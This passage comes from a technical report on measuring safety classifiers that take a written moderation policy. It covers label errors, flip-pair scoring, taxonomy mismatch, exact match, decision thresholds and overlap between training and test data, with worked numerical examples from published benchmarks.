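5. People make a last round of corrections, again concentrating on items with conflicting labels.

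The F1 here treats the labels from one wording as correct and those from the other as predictions. If 300 of 1,000 items are violations under both wordings, an F1 of 0.9 means that about 67 others are violations under only one, because 2 × 300 / (2 × 300 + 67) = 0.90.

This is an efficient way to find vague language, but nobody reads the items whose labels match. As in any rewording test, a labeller that ignored the policy would score an F1 of 1.0. SafetyKit doesn't ignore the policy, since its labels differ between CoPE's stricter and looser policy variants, but it can still misread a rule the same way in both wordings. Suppose it is wrong on 80 of 1,000 items under each wording, and 60 of those errors are the same. The team would correct the 40 mismatches and leave 60 wrong labels in place. Reading a random sample of the matching items would show how common such errors are.

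The method's stopping rule also doesn't match its aim. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that people agree on, with an F1 of at least 0.9, but their rule for ending the revisions compares one tool with itself.

### PolicyShiftBench: recorded facts and fixed rules

PolicyShiftBench uses fixed rules to turn facts about an image into a label, so nobody judges directly whether the image violates a policy. According to *PolicyShiftGuard*, the facts came from three models that accept images. Each model answered 53 yes-or-no questions about every image, and the majority answer to each question was used.

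The table shows how four of the published nudity rules apply to two invented images, a classical painting of a nude and an anatomical chart of the outside of the body.

| Policy | When exposed genitals or female nipples are allowed | Painting | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | In art, sport or cultural customs | no violation | violation |
| Family-safe | Never | violation | violation |
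| Creative community | In art or medical material | no violation | no violation |
| Medical reference | In medical material | violation | no violation |

Once the facts are recorded, a new policy that depends only on those facts requires one more rule, not another round of annotation. The method also makes mistakes easier to trace. For example, the chart's label under the general social-media policy is questionable. The policy's text lists "Medical/educational content" as allowed, but its list of blocked content makes exceptions only for art, sport and cultural customs, and the rule follows the blocked list. A model that relied on the allowed list would lose a point even though its answer was based on the policy. Readers can find this conflict because the developers published both the text and the rule.

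All three models agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 answers. Much of that agreement was easy because most of the 53 features are plainly absent from most images. The models disagreed on the other 11,882 answers, an average of about 1.3 contested facts for each of the 8,973 images. Contested facts are probably more common in the benchmark, which favours images near the boundaries between policies. Unanimous answers can also be wrong, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

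The human audit gives a better idea of how many labels are wrong. Reviewers who hadn't seen the labels agreed with them 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. Reviewers who had seen the labels judged 95% of them reasonable.

The true rate of wrong labels is plausibly between 5% and 12%. The blind reviewers had to apply seven policies at once, so some of their disagreements were surely their own mistakes. But people who see a proposed answer are more likely to accept it, so 5% may be too low. The developers also ran the audit themselves, and an outside group would have less reason to be lenient.

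### ModerationBench: people and a published policy

People can also label the content directly. For ModerationBench, two researchers first labelled a pilot set of 100 posts separately, using Bluesky's definitions. They discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook with rules for difficult cases, such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. They then labelled all 4,000 posts independently, settled some disagreements by discussion and left the rest to a third researcher.

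The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.813. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The annotators disagreed on 314 posts, so they agreed on about 92%. They labelled about 30% of posts unsafe, which gives a chance agreement of 58% and a kappa of (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.81.

Agreement was weaker on difficult posts. Of the 314 disagreements, 163 were on the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged and none were on the 1,000 posts from verified organisations. The same calculation for the flagged posts alone gives a kappa of only about 0.4. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats.

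The codebook made the labels more consistent, but it also made them match the text that the models received less closely. Bluesky's definition of "rude" covers crude language "without constructive purpose", but the annotators treated strong language as safe if it wasn't aimed at anyone. A post that swears about the weather arguably violates the definition but is labeled safe, so a model that followed the definition literally would be marked wrong.

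The longest prompts added Bluesky's community guidelines and a set of detailed rules to the label definitions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers wrote substitutes. They had Claude Sonnet draft some from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses, and took phrases for the human-applied labels from Bluesky's transparency report. Models flagged most often when they received only the label definitions, and the detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates. Some of the extra flags under the short prompt may have been correct given only those definitions.

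Some posts may have no single correct label. When two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled a flagged post differently, two researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their kappa was 0.27. Part of the drop from 0.813 comes from choosing only contested posts and offering four answers instead of two, but a tester is also likely to choose contested posts for flip pairs. None of the annotators was a professional moderator. The researchers suggest adding expert judgments, particularly for political and other subjective categories.

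### What label errors do to the scores

Let e be the probability that a label is wrong. A perfect model scores 1 − e on single items. On flip pairs it gets credit only if both labels are right, so it scores about (1 − e)² if the errors are independent. With e = 0.1, it scores 90% on single items and about 81% on pairs.

Label errors are not always independent, because in PolicyShiftBench one wrong fact can make both labels of a pair wrong. If the three models record the blood in a film still as real, the image gets the wrong label under the news archive's policy, which forbids only fictional gore, and under the games shop's policy, which forbids only real bloodshed. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect model would score 90% on pairs if every error affected both labels of a pair, and 80% if no pair contained more than one error.

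How the tester finds the pairs can matter far more. Suppose the tester labels 1,000 items under two policies and keeps the items whose labels differ. Some of these are false flip pairs, whose labels differ only because one is wrong. The table assumes independent errors with e = 0.1.

| Items on which the policies really disagree | Pairs the tester keeps | Kept pairs with both labels right | Perfect model's pair score |
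|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 244 | 81 | 33% |
| 500 | 500 | 405 | 81% |
| 900 | 756 | 729 | 96% |

If the two policies disagree on only a tenth of the items, two thirds of the kept pairs are faulty. A tester who searches a large pool of ordinary content for flip pairs should therefore have someone check every pair found. Checking the pairs takes much less work than relabelling the whole pool, and it removes the errors that do the most damage.

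### When a language model labels the test

A classifier that makes the same errors as the labeller can score higher than one that applies the policy correctly. Suppose a language model labels a test set and gets 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier that applies the policy correctly would score 90%, while one trained to copy the labeller could score 100%.

CoPE is exposed to this problem because SafetyKit produced most of the labels for both its training and its test. Keeping the test policies and content out of training doesn't remove the problem, since the labeller's habits carry over to new policies. PolicyShiftBench is less exposed because its three labelling models only recorded facts, and rules produced the verdicts from those facts. A tested model that misreads images in the same way as those three models would still score higher than it should.

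To measure the effect, people who have not seen the machine's labels can label a random sample of the test. If a classifier gives the same label as the machine on most of the items where the people and the machine disagree, its score partly reflects imitation of the machine.

### The toxicity results for CoPE-B

Zentropi's results for CoPE-B, the successor to CoPE-A-9B, show most clearly that machine-assisted labels are hard to interpret. Zentropi produced the labels with a four-pass process assisted by language models and tested CoPE-B on policies and content that were not in the training data. Some of the results for toxic speech follow.

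| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CoPE-A-9B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B, the model CoPE-B is based on | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 found every violation, but 59% of its flags were false alarms. These figures seem to come from a small test, since all the recall values Zentropi reports for this subject fit a test with 33 violations. If there were 33, GPT-5.4 raised about 47 false alarms and CoPE-B about 9.

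One explanation is that GPT-5.4 applied its own definition of toxicity instead of the policy's. In the original CoPE work, Chakrabarti and colleagues defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other participants in the conversation. If the new test policies keep that limit, a model using a general definition would also flag insults aimed at absent politicians or celebrities, and would have high recall and low precision. ShieldGemma, which Zentropi classes as a fixed-taxonomy model, has almost the same results as GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 doesn't overflag on every subject, since its precision was 0.95 on self-harm and 0.88 on hate speech.

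GPT-5.4 may instead have used the policy but had difficulty applying it. A single forum comment doesn't always show whether its target is taking part in the conversation, and a cautious model might flag doubtful cases. Zentropi itself refers to the "unique nature" of the toxicity policy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason about written policies, so its low precision fits this explanation, but the models could still share a general idea of toxicity.

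The labels could also reflect Zentropi's interpretation of its policies where that differs from the text. Both CoPE models learned from the company's labels, and they have the two highest F1 scores. CoPE-B's precision is 0.28 higher than that of its base Gemma model. Fine-tuning may have made CoPE-B follow policy text more closely or reproduce the company's interpretation, and either would raise its score here.

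CoPE-A's scores depend heavily on the test. Its precision was 93% on the older toxicity test and 67% on the new one, and its F1 fell from 90% to 77%. Differences in the policies, the content and the labelling process may all have contributed to the drop.

Zentropi suggests a similar explanation for CoPE-B's weak result on sexual content, where its recall is 0.98 but its precision is only 0.69, down from its predecessor's 0.98. According to the model card, users can address this by writing a policy "well-matched to your golden dataset", meaning their own set of trusted labels. That is sensible advice for an operator who knows which decisions it wants. But if a mismatch between the policy and the labels can cause CoPE-B's false alarms, it can also cause GPT-5.4's.

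The published scores can't show which explanation is right, but a small follow-up could. People with no connection to Zentropi could read the toxicity policy and label GPT-5.4's false alarms, mixed with other items so that they don't know which are in dispute. If they mostly agree with Zentropi's labels, GPT-5.4 misapplied the policy, and running it again without the policy would help show whether it used the text at all. If they mostly agree with GPT-5.4, the labels are wrong. If they disagree with one another, the policy is ambiguous and those items shouldn't count against any model.

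### The cost of using only clear policies

Testers can avoid many of these disputes by using only policies that people apply consistently. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. They also avoided rules such as a ban on "offensive content about protected groups", because a model can apply such a rule from its own idea of what is offensive. A rule that defines violence and lists the protected groups requires the model to use the policy's text, especially if the definition or the list is unusual.

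Limiting the test to clear rules makes the labels more reliable and a failure easier to interpret, but the result then applies only to clear policies. Bluesky's software applies the labels for nudity, gore and self-harm, while human moderators apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. An operator might most want a policy-conditioned classifier for the labels that humans apply, and the test would leave out most of these. A classifier could follow an exact list of protected groups perfectly and still misinterpret what the policy's writers meant by "without constructive purpose".

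Chakrabarti and colleagues reply that the restriction may be useful in itself, because it forces operators to write down criteria they would otherwise leave to shared judgment. They also point out that large platforms already give frontline reviewers exact rules and little discretion. The clear policies used in a test may therefore resemble a platform's internal rules more than its public guidelines, which are usually all that outside testers can access.

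A test can include vague rules if the tester doesn't assume that every item has one correct label. Several people label each item independently, and the tester publishes how they voted. If 60% of readers consider a post rude, no classifier can agree with a randomly chosen reader about it more than 60% of the time, so an error on that post means little. Flip pairs should come from items that nearly all readers agree on under both policies. The tester can report the divided items separately, to show how often a classifier gives a confident answer where people disagree.

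## Scoring when the taxonomies do not match

A classifier may use different categories from the test set, even when every item has a correct label under the target policy. A test set might label a post as harassment, while the classifier can only report hate, violence or self-harm. If the classifier flags the post as hate, the tester can count the answer as right because the post is a violation, or as wrong because the category doesn't match. Inan and colleagues faced this choice when they compared Llama Guard with moderation services that had other categories, and they used three scoring methods.

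### Three scoring methods

The first method ignores which category the classifier chose. A service such as OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score s_c(x) for each of its own categories c, and the highest one becomes the overall score:

s(x) = max(s₁(x), s₂(x), …, sₙ(x))

The correct label is 1 if the item violates any category of the target taxonomy and 0 otherwise.

The second method, one-versus-all, tests one target category k at a time. The prompt contains only that category. The correct label is 1 if the item violates k and 0 otherwise, even if it violates other categories.

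The third method, one-versus-benign, keeps the same positives but drops every item that violates only other categories. Inan and colleagues used it for services with fixed categories, because they saw no straightforward way to match each service's scores to the target categories. They caution that this method can remove the hardest negatives and so produce optimistic results.

Suppose a test set has 10 items that violate the target category, 20 that violate only other categories and 70 benign ones. Classifier A flags all 30 violations, whatever category is in the prompt. Classifier B uses the category in the prompt but makes mistakes. Given only the target category, it flags 9 of the 10 target violations, 2 of the 20 other violations and 1 benign item. Given all the categories, it flags 27 of the 30 violations and 1 benign item.

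| Scoring method | Positives | Negatives | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories together | 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| One-versus-all | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| One-versus-benign | 10 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under one-versus-all, A has a precision of 10/30 and a recall of 1.00, so its F1 is 2 × 0.33 × 1.00 / (0.33 + 1.00) = 0.50. The third method drops the 20 other violations, which raises A's precision to 10/10 and its F1 to 1.00. A's score then no longer shows that it ignores the category, and A ranks above B.

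### When one-versus-benign is too harsh

The third method can also make a classifier look worse than it is. On the prompts in Llama Guard's own test set, Inan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.099 for GPT-4 on Guns & Illegal Weapons, against 0.742 for Llama Guard. GPT-4 caught 97% of the violations in that category, but its F1 was low because its precision was 0.052.

The published figures suggest how this happened. GPT-4's overall precision of 0.717 and recall of 0.947 imply that it flagged about 35% of the benign prompts, or roughly 2,530 when scaled up to the whole dataset. The table shows what GPT-4's precision would be in each category if all of those false alarms counted against that category.

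| Category | Prompts | GPT-4's recall | Published precision | Calculated, one-versus-benign | Calculated, one-versus-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 0.983 | 0.595 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 0.865 | 0.379 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 0.941 | 0.093 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 0.971 | 0.052 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
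| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 1.000 | 0.039 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The one-versus-benign column closely matches the published precision, so the researchers probably reused GPT-4's overall decision for every category. If so, a false alarm about a harmless cooking question lowers precision in all six categories, and most in the smallest ones. Llama Guard was prompted with one category at a time, so a false alarm about drugs didn't affect its score on guns. GPT-4 can also be prompted with one category at a time, and doing so would have made the comparison fairer.

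### Why scores by category are lower

On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard's AUPRC for individual categories was lower than its overall 0.847. Inan and colleagues attribute this to one-versus-all scoring combined with the difference in policies. The model's score drops when it recognises a violation but assigns it to the wrong category, which is likely wherever OpenAI's taxonomy splits a category that Llama Guard treats as one. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps.

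A lower score by category doesn't by itself indicate a mismatch. On Llama Guard's own test set, where the training policy and the target policy are the same, its overall AUPRC for prompts was 0.945, and its six category scores ranged from 0.692 to 0.944. Part of the reason is that a high AUPRC is harder to achieve on a small category. A random ranking scores about 0.48 on the whole set but 0.012 on Guns & Illegal Weapons.

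The tester can find the cause of false alarms in a one-versus-all run by sorting them into two groups. False alarms on items that violate other categories suggest that the classifier isn't using the category it was given, while false alarms on benign items suggest that it flags too much in general.

### Exact match over several policies

A tester can also put several policies in one prompt and ask for a label under each. Exact match, which OpenAI calls multi-policy accuracy, is the share of items on which the model gets every label right. OpenAI used this measure in October 2025 for an internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI also tested the models on its 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat, a public set of users' queries to an open-source chatbot. The table gives the results in percent. OpenAI fine-tuned the gpt-oss models to make gpt-oss-safeguard, and Safety Reasoner is its internal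 tool for the same task.

| Model | Internal test, exact match | 2022 set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points on the internal test but only 2.5 points on the 2022 set. Some of this difference comes from how exact match is calculated. If a model labels each of k policies correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its exact match is p^k, so an exact match of E corresponds to a per-policy accuracy of E^(1/k).

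OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each input had, so the numbers of policies below are only illustrations.

| Policies per item | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, per policy | gpt-oss-120b, per policy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 32.5% | 13.8 |
| 3 | 77.4% | 68.8% | 8.6 |
| 7 | 89.6% | 85.2% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 96.2% | 94.5% | 1.7 |

Scoring by exact match across seven policies makes the gap about three times as large as it is for a single policy. An exact-match score of 46.3% would mean about 90% accuracy per policy, so the low absolute scores are less alarming than they look.

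Independence is a strong assumption, because a post that is hard to judge under one policy is often hard to judge under others. Without that assumption, an exact match of 46.3% over seven policies could mean an average accuracy anywhere from 46.3% to 92.3%. The average is 46.3% if the model gets all seven labels wrong whenever it fails, and 92.3% if it gets only one wrong. OpenAI could show the actual average by publishing the accuracy for each policy.

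The 2022 set may also understate the difference between the models. OpenAI ran it with its current internal policies, after adapting one to account for later changes, so a model that follows those policies exactly may still disagree with some of the 2022 labels. On the internal test, some of the 13.8 points may reflect how well the models handle long prompts with several policies, because OpenAI warns in its user guide that additional policies in a prompt cause "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

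A model can also do well on exact match without reading the policies closely. If one policy covers hate and another covers self-harm, it can often assign the right labels by recognising the subject of the post. The pair score is a stricter form of exact match that uses two policies requiring opposite labels for the same content.

### Items that violate nothing

A model can get a high exact-match score by reporting no violations. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 records of requests and actions by AI agents. The policies had up to 100 rules, and the models had to list every rule that was broken. Half of the records complied with the policy supplied, so a model that always answered "none" would get an exact match of 50%.

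The table's results are in percent, except in the last column. Rule F1 pools the decisions on individual rules across all records. The fourth column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Accuracy, violation or not | Exact match, all records | Exact match, violating records | Rule F1 | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 56.5 | 2 |
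| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1 | 61.0 | 43.2 | 51.2 | 103 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 77.1 | 57.4 | 74.1 | 8 |

GPT-5.2 found 78% of the broken rules, but its exact match of 52.7% is hardly better than a model would get by never reporting a violation, because only 44% of the rules it listed had been broken. Gemini has the higher exact match on all records, but GPT-5.2 scores higher on the violating ones. Reporting the violating records separately removes the credit for empty answers.

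Invalid answers affect the ranking too. Feng and colleagues count them as errors, including answers that list the right rules in the wrong order. GPT-5.2 ranks above Gemini in the accuracy column, but when only valid answers are counted, Gemini was right about whether there was a violation 80.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% for GPT-5.2. An operator who needs usable output should count invalid answers as failures, but a tester who wants to know whether a model uses the policy should also report accuracy on valid answers alone.

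OpenAI hasn't published the share of its internal test items that violate none of the policies, so it's unclear how far 32.5% is above the score for always answering "no violation".

### Averages over policies

A pooled score is calculated over the whole test set, so policies with many items dominate it. If a classifier is right on 95% of 900 items under one policy and 35% of 100 items under another, its pooled accuracy is 89%. The unweighted average, which gives each policy equal importance, is 65%.

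Both can hide a failure on one policy or category. In *BELLS-O* (2026), for example, OpenAI's fixed-category model omni-moderation detected 74% of harmful content on average, but the rate ranged from 38% to 95% across eleven categories. *BELLS-O* gives a 95% interval for each category, which is useful because each rate comes from only 100 harmful examples. For 38%, the interval is about 29% to 48%.

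Piao and colleagues average scores over SafeEditBench's five policies. They use F1 for four of them and accuracy for the loosest, where F1 is meaningless because every image is safe. One of their models, fine-tuned on the loosest policy, learned to call everything safe. It would get 100% on that policy and scored 0% on the other four, for an average of 20%. The average alone would not distinguish it from a model that scored 20% on every policy.

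*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result alongside the average. Its benchmark, FlexBench, gives each item one of five severity levels and moves the boundary between safe and unsafe to create strict, moderate and loose settings. The table shows F1 on user prompts, in percent. The first row is calculated from the share of violations in each setting.

| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
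|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Violations becoming rarer accounts for about 12 of the 16 points by which Qwen3Guard's F1 falls, though Ding and colleagues interpret the fall as inconsistency between settings. Violations make up 50% of the items in the strict setting, 37.5% in the moderate one and 25% in the loose one, and F1 usually falls when violations become rarer. A classifier that caught 83% of violations and wrongly flagged 17% of other items in all three settings would have F1 scores of 83%, 79% and 71%, a fall of 12 points.

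Recall and the false positive rate (the share of permitted items that a classifier flags) don't have this problem. Kang and colleagues report both alongside F1 for Poly-Guard.

### Decision thresholds

Most classifiers that return a score need a threshold to turn it into a decision, and the best threshold depends on the policy. Inan and colleagues set every threshold to 0.5 when they compared precision and recall. At 0.5, OpenAI's Moderation API had an F1 of 0.389 on Llama Guard's test prompts. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.65, so a lower threshold would have raised the API's F1 considerably, even though its taxonomy left out many of the violations.

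No single setting suits every policy. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial", which its strict setting counts as unsafe and its loose setting counts as safe. In Ding and colleagues' results, switching from strict to loose raised the model's F1 from 68.5% to 81.0% on OpenAI's moderation set but lowered it from 86.2% to 82.4% on Aegis 2.0, another public benchmark. The 12.5-point gain on OpenAI's set came without any change to the model or the policy, and it is five times gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's lead over its base model on that set.

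The number of categories also affects the false alarm rate. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested Shieldstral on Bluesky's policy by running it ten times on each post, once per harm label. The paper kept Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5 and treated a post as safe only if all ten scores were below it. If each run has a 2% chance of a false alarm on a safe post, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A threshold that works well for one category can therefore be too low when a tester takes the maximum score over many categories.

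Developers of fixed-taxonomy classifiers can adjust for this in advance. *PGuard* (2026) describes one with a separate threshold for each category, and different values for users' messages and chatbots' replies. A category that an operator has just written into the prompt has no preset threshold, and choosing one requires some labelled examples.

However, refitting the threshold for each target policy can make a classifier look adaptable even if it never sees the policy. FlexGuard gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100 without receiving the target policy, and the operator chooses the threshold. It had the best average on FlexBench because the three settings differ only in strictness, so the tester could adjust for each one by moving the threshold.

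The main result should therefore use a threshold fixed before anyone looks at labels under the target policy. A second result, with the threshold refitted on separate items, shows how much of the error came from the threshold. If refitting removes most of the error, the classifier ranked the items well and only needed a different threshold; otherwise, its ranking doesn't fit the policy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) helps predict whether a threshold will carry over to the target policy. To compute it, the tester groups items by the classifier's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A classifier that ignores the policy in its prompt can be well calibrated under its training policy but confidently wrong where the target policy differs. *UniGuard* (2026) reports ECE alongside F1 on benchmarks whose policies or formats were new to the model. Averaged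 over three of these benchmarks, its 0.6-billion-parameter model had an ECE 35.4 points lower than that of a Qwen3Guard model of the same size.

AUPRC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but some systems provide no probability to rank items by. Kang and colleagues left AUPRC out because many commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't return the probability that an item is unsafe. In Inan and colleagues' comparison, Microsoft's service instead returned a whole-number severity from 0 to 6 for each category.

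### Comparing models that lack the category

If a fixed-category model has no category for the target rule, a low score shows only that the category is missing. For example, in Inan and colleagues' comparison of prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API had an AUPRC of 0.035 on Guns & Illegal Weapons and 0.085 on Regulated or Controlled Substances. A random ranking would score about 0.022 and 0.073 under one-versus-benign scoring.

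Leaving out the categories that the model's taxonomy lacks makes the comparison fairer to the model but hides a limitation that matters to an operator. Reporting three numbers is better: the share of target violations that the model's taxonomy covers, its score on the covered part, and its score on the whole test. The first two help show whether a low overall score comes from missing categories or poor detection. The third shows how well the model would perform for an operator with this policy.

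For models that can take a policy, the tester should supply it through the intended input and also run the model with its own categories. The Bluesky researchers tested a model under its native policy and again with Bluesky's definitions in its place. Feng and colleagues instead gave Qwen3Guard the policy as extra context, although the model keeps its fixed taxonomy. The 8-billion-parameter version caught only 2% of the violations in DynaBench. Feng and colleagues also gave no rule-level scores to models that return only yes or no, which is fairer than counting the missing lists of violated rules as wrong.

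A very weak baseline can make a new model's gain look larger than it is. *UniGuard* reports an F1 60.5 points higher than Qwen3Guard's on PolicyGuardBench, so Qwen3Guard's F1 was below 40%. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced the benchmark with a balanced set of 59,997 pairs of policies and agent records. If UniGuard's test was balanced too, answering "violation" every time would have given an F1 of 67%. Much of the gain may therefore come from comparing the new model with one that rarely flags anything outside its own taxonomy.

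### Which scores to report together

The scores below together cover detection, policy reading and the choice of threshold, which no single score does. Most of them can be calculated from the same set of outputs.

| Score | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate for each policy | Missed violations and false alarms, whatever the share of violations | Whether the policy caused the decisions |
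| F1 next to the F1 for flagging everything | Whether the classifier beats a trivial strategy | Which kind of error it makes |
| One-versus-all score for each category | Whether it flags only the category in the prompt | Errors in combining several categories |
| Pair score | Whether labels change correctly when the policy changes | Accuracy on ordinary content |
| Exact match on violating items, with the number of policies | Whether it finds every violation and adds no others | Which policy caused the error |
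| Results with a fixed and a refitted threshold | Whether a poor result comes from the cut-off or the ranking | Whether a good ranking came from reading the policy |
| Score without the policy or the violated rule | How much the decisions depend on the text | Whether the classifier would follow a different rule |
| Number of invalid answers | Whether format errors lowered the other scores | Errors in valid answers |

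A tester who can report only a few of these measures should report the pair score and each policy's recall and false positive rate. If the test has no flip pairs, the best substitute is the rule-deletion run that Li and colleagues used, because it also changes the correct label without changing the content.

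## Benchmarks that overlap with the training data

A classifier can score higher on a benchmark than it would on new material if its training data overlap with the benchmark. In the simplest case, the training data include the test items themselves. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report in *Baszta* that they trained a Polish safety classifier on a pool of 26,248 texts that included 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a public benchmark. They had added the benchmark's test split to the pool as an ordinary training source, and noticed the overlap only when they compared the texts.

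Their classifier achieved an F1 of 0.997 at separating safe from unsafe items on PL-Guard. On four other public benchmarks, it scored between 0.56 and 0.67 after they removed every item that matched the training pool. Those benchmarks also define violations differently, so memorisation may explain only part of the gap.

A classifier may have learned a benchmark's rules, or its annotators' habits, without seeing any of the test items. Deleting the items that the benchmark shares with the training data is therefore not enough to test whether the classifier follows the policy in its prompt.

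### Six kinds of overlap

| Shared with the training data | Example | What it can add to the score | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same items | PL-Guard in the Polish training pool | Remembered labels | Deleting the matching items |
| Other items from the same source | Llama Guard's own test set, a random quarter of one dataset | Familiar subjects and phrasing | Content from a new source |
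| The same annotators or labelling model | SafetyKit's labels in both CoPE's training data and its test | The labeller's habits, including mistakes | Labels from other people |
| The same category definitions | A new test set labelled under Llama Guard's original categories | Boundaries learned in training | Rules that require different labels |
| The same policy text | The half of PolicyShiftBench that uses the training policies | A learned response to that text | New policies |
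| A general notion of harm | Most public safety benchmarks | Judgments that need no policy | Items on which the policy contradicts that notion |

Medical imaging has a similar problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, a 2026 audit of brain-scan datasets, distinguishes duplicate scans, different scans of one patient, and differences between hospitals or other sources that reveal the diagnosis. A search for duplicates finds only the first of these.

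Safety datasets can reveal the label in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) took some of its harmful prompts from a collection that contained only harmful ones, and most of its benign prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. A classifier could label many of these prompts correctly by recognising the style of each collection.

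A benchmark's labels can overlap with those in the training data even when the two share no items. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA safety dataset in which three language models helped to label the chatbot's replies by majority vote. The researchers chose the models and their prompts by how well their labels agreed with WildGuard's. A classifier trained on this dataset therefore learns some of WildGuard's judgments, which could help it on WildGuard's benchmark.

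A general notion of harm is the hardest overlap to remove, because a language model learns it from ordinary text before any safety training. The specialised datasets then teach much the same notion. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, and another on Aegis 2.0, both with written reasoning. The two models had average F1 scores of 0.841 and 0.846, respectively, on the same ordinary safety benchmarks. The datasets have different prompts and taxonomies, but training on either was enough to prepare a model for these benchmarks.

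### How much copied items matter

Let c be the share of test items that also appear in the training data, m the classifier's accuracy on those items, and a its accuracy on the rest. The copied items raise overall accuracy by c(m − a). If 20% of the items are copies, and the classifier is right on 95% of them and 80% of the others, the copies raise overall accuracy by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

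The most detailed recent audit found less overlap than that. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared the training data of their small Russian and English safety classifier with the benchmarks they had used to test it. About 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts overlapped with the training data, as did 3.2% of ToxicChat and 0.42% of OpenAI's 2022 moderation set.

Removing the 199 exact matches from Aegis 2.0 changed the classifier's F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The strictest filtering rule, which removed about a fifth of the prompts, lowered F1 to 0.809. On ToxicChat, removing matches changed F1 by at most 0.017. The classifier seems to have gained little from seeing the matching items in training.

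Removing test items that match the training data doesn't make the remaining items independent of it. On WildGuardMix's test split, removing matches changed F1 by less than 0.005, but Oblakov and colleagues still don't count the split as an independent check, because they trained on the same dataset's training split. The remaining test items have the same origin and labelling guidelines as the training items.

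Copied items also distort the results less in a test built from flip pairs. A classifier that has memorized the label "toxic" for a ToxicChat message and gives it under every policy gets a pair score of 0. A tester can therefore reuse well-known public content if the policies are new. This may not work if the classifier's training data contain the same content under several similar policies, because the classifier could have memorized which label goes with which kind of policy.

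### What "held out" can mean

Developers use "held out" for anything from a random quarter of the training dataset to a subject the model has never been trained on. The table orders some of the evaluations in this report by what was new to the model. A benchmark can belong in different rows for different models.

| What is new | Model and evaluation | What the test still shares with training |
|---|---|---|
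| Content | Llama Guard on its own test set | The source, annotators and policy |
| Content | Sreedhar and colleagues' models on the test split of their training dataset | The source, labelling guidelines and taxonomy |
| Wording of the policy | CoPE-B on Zentropi's held-out policies | The labelling process and probably the subjects |
| Rule | PolicyShiftGuard on PolicyShiftBench's held-out policies | The seven risk categories |
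| Rule | DynaGuard on DynaBench | The designers and the form of the conversations |
| Category | The first Llama Guard on the harassment items in OpenAI's 2022 set | A closely related category, Violence & Hate |
| Subject area | SafeVision on Gambling and Cults | A general notion of harm |
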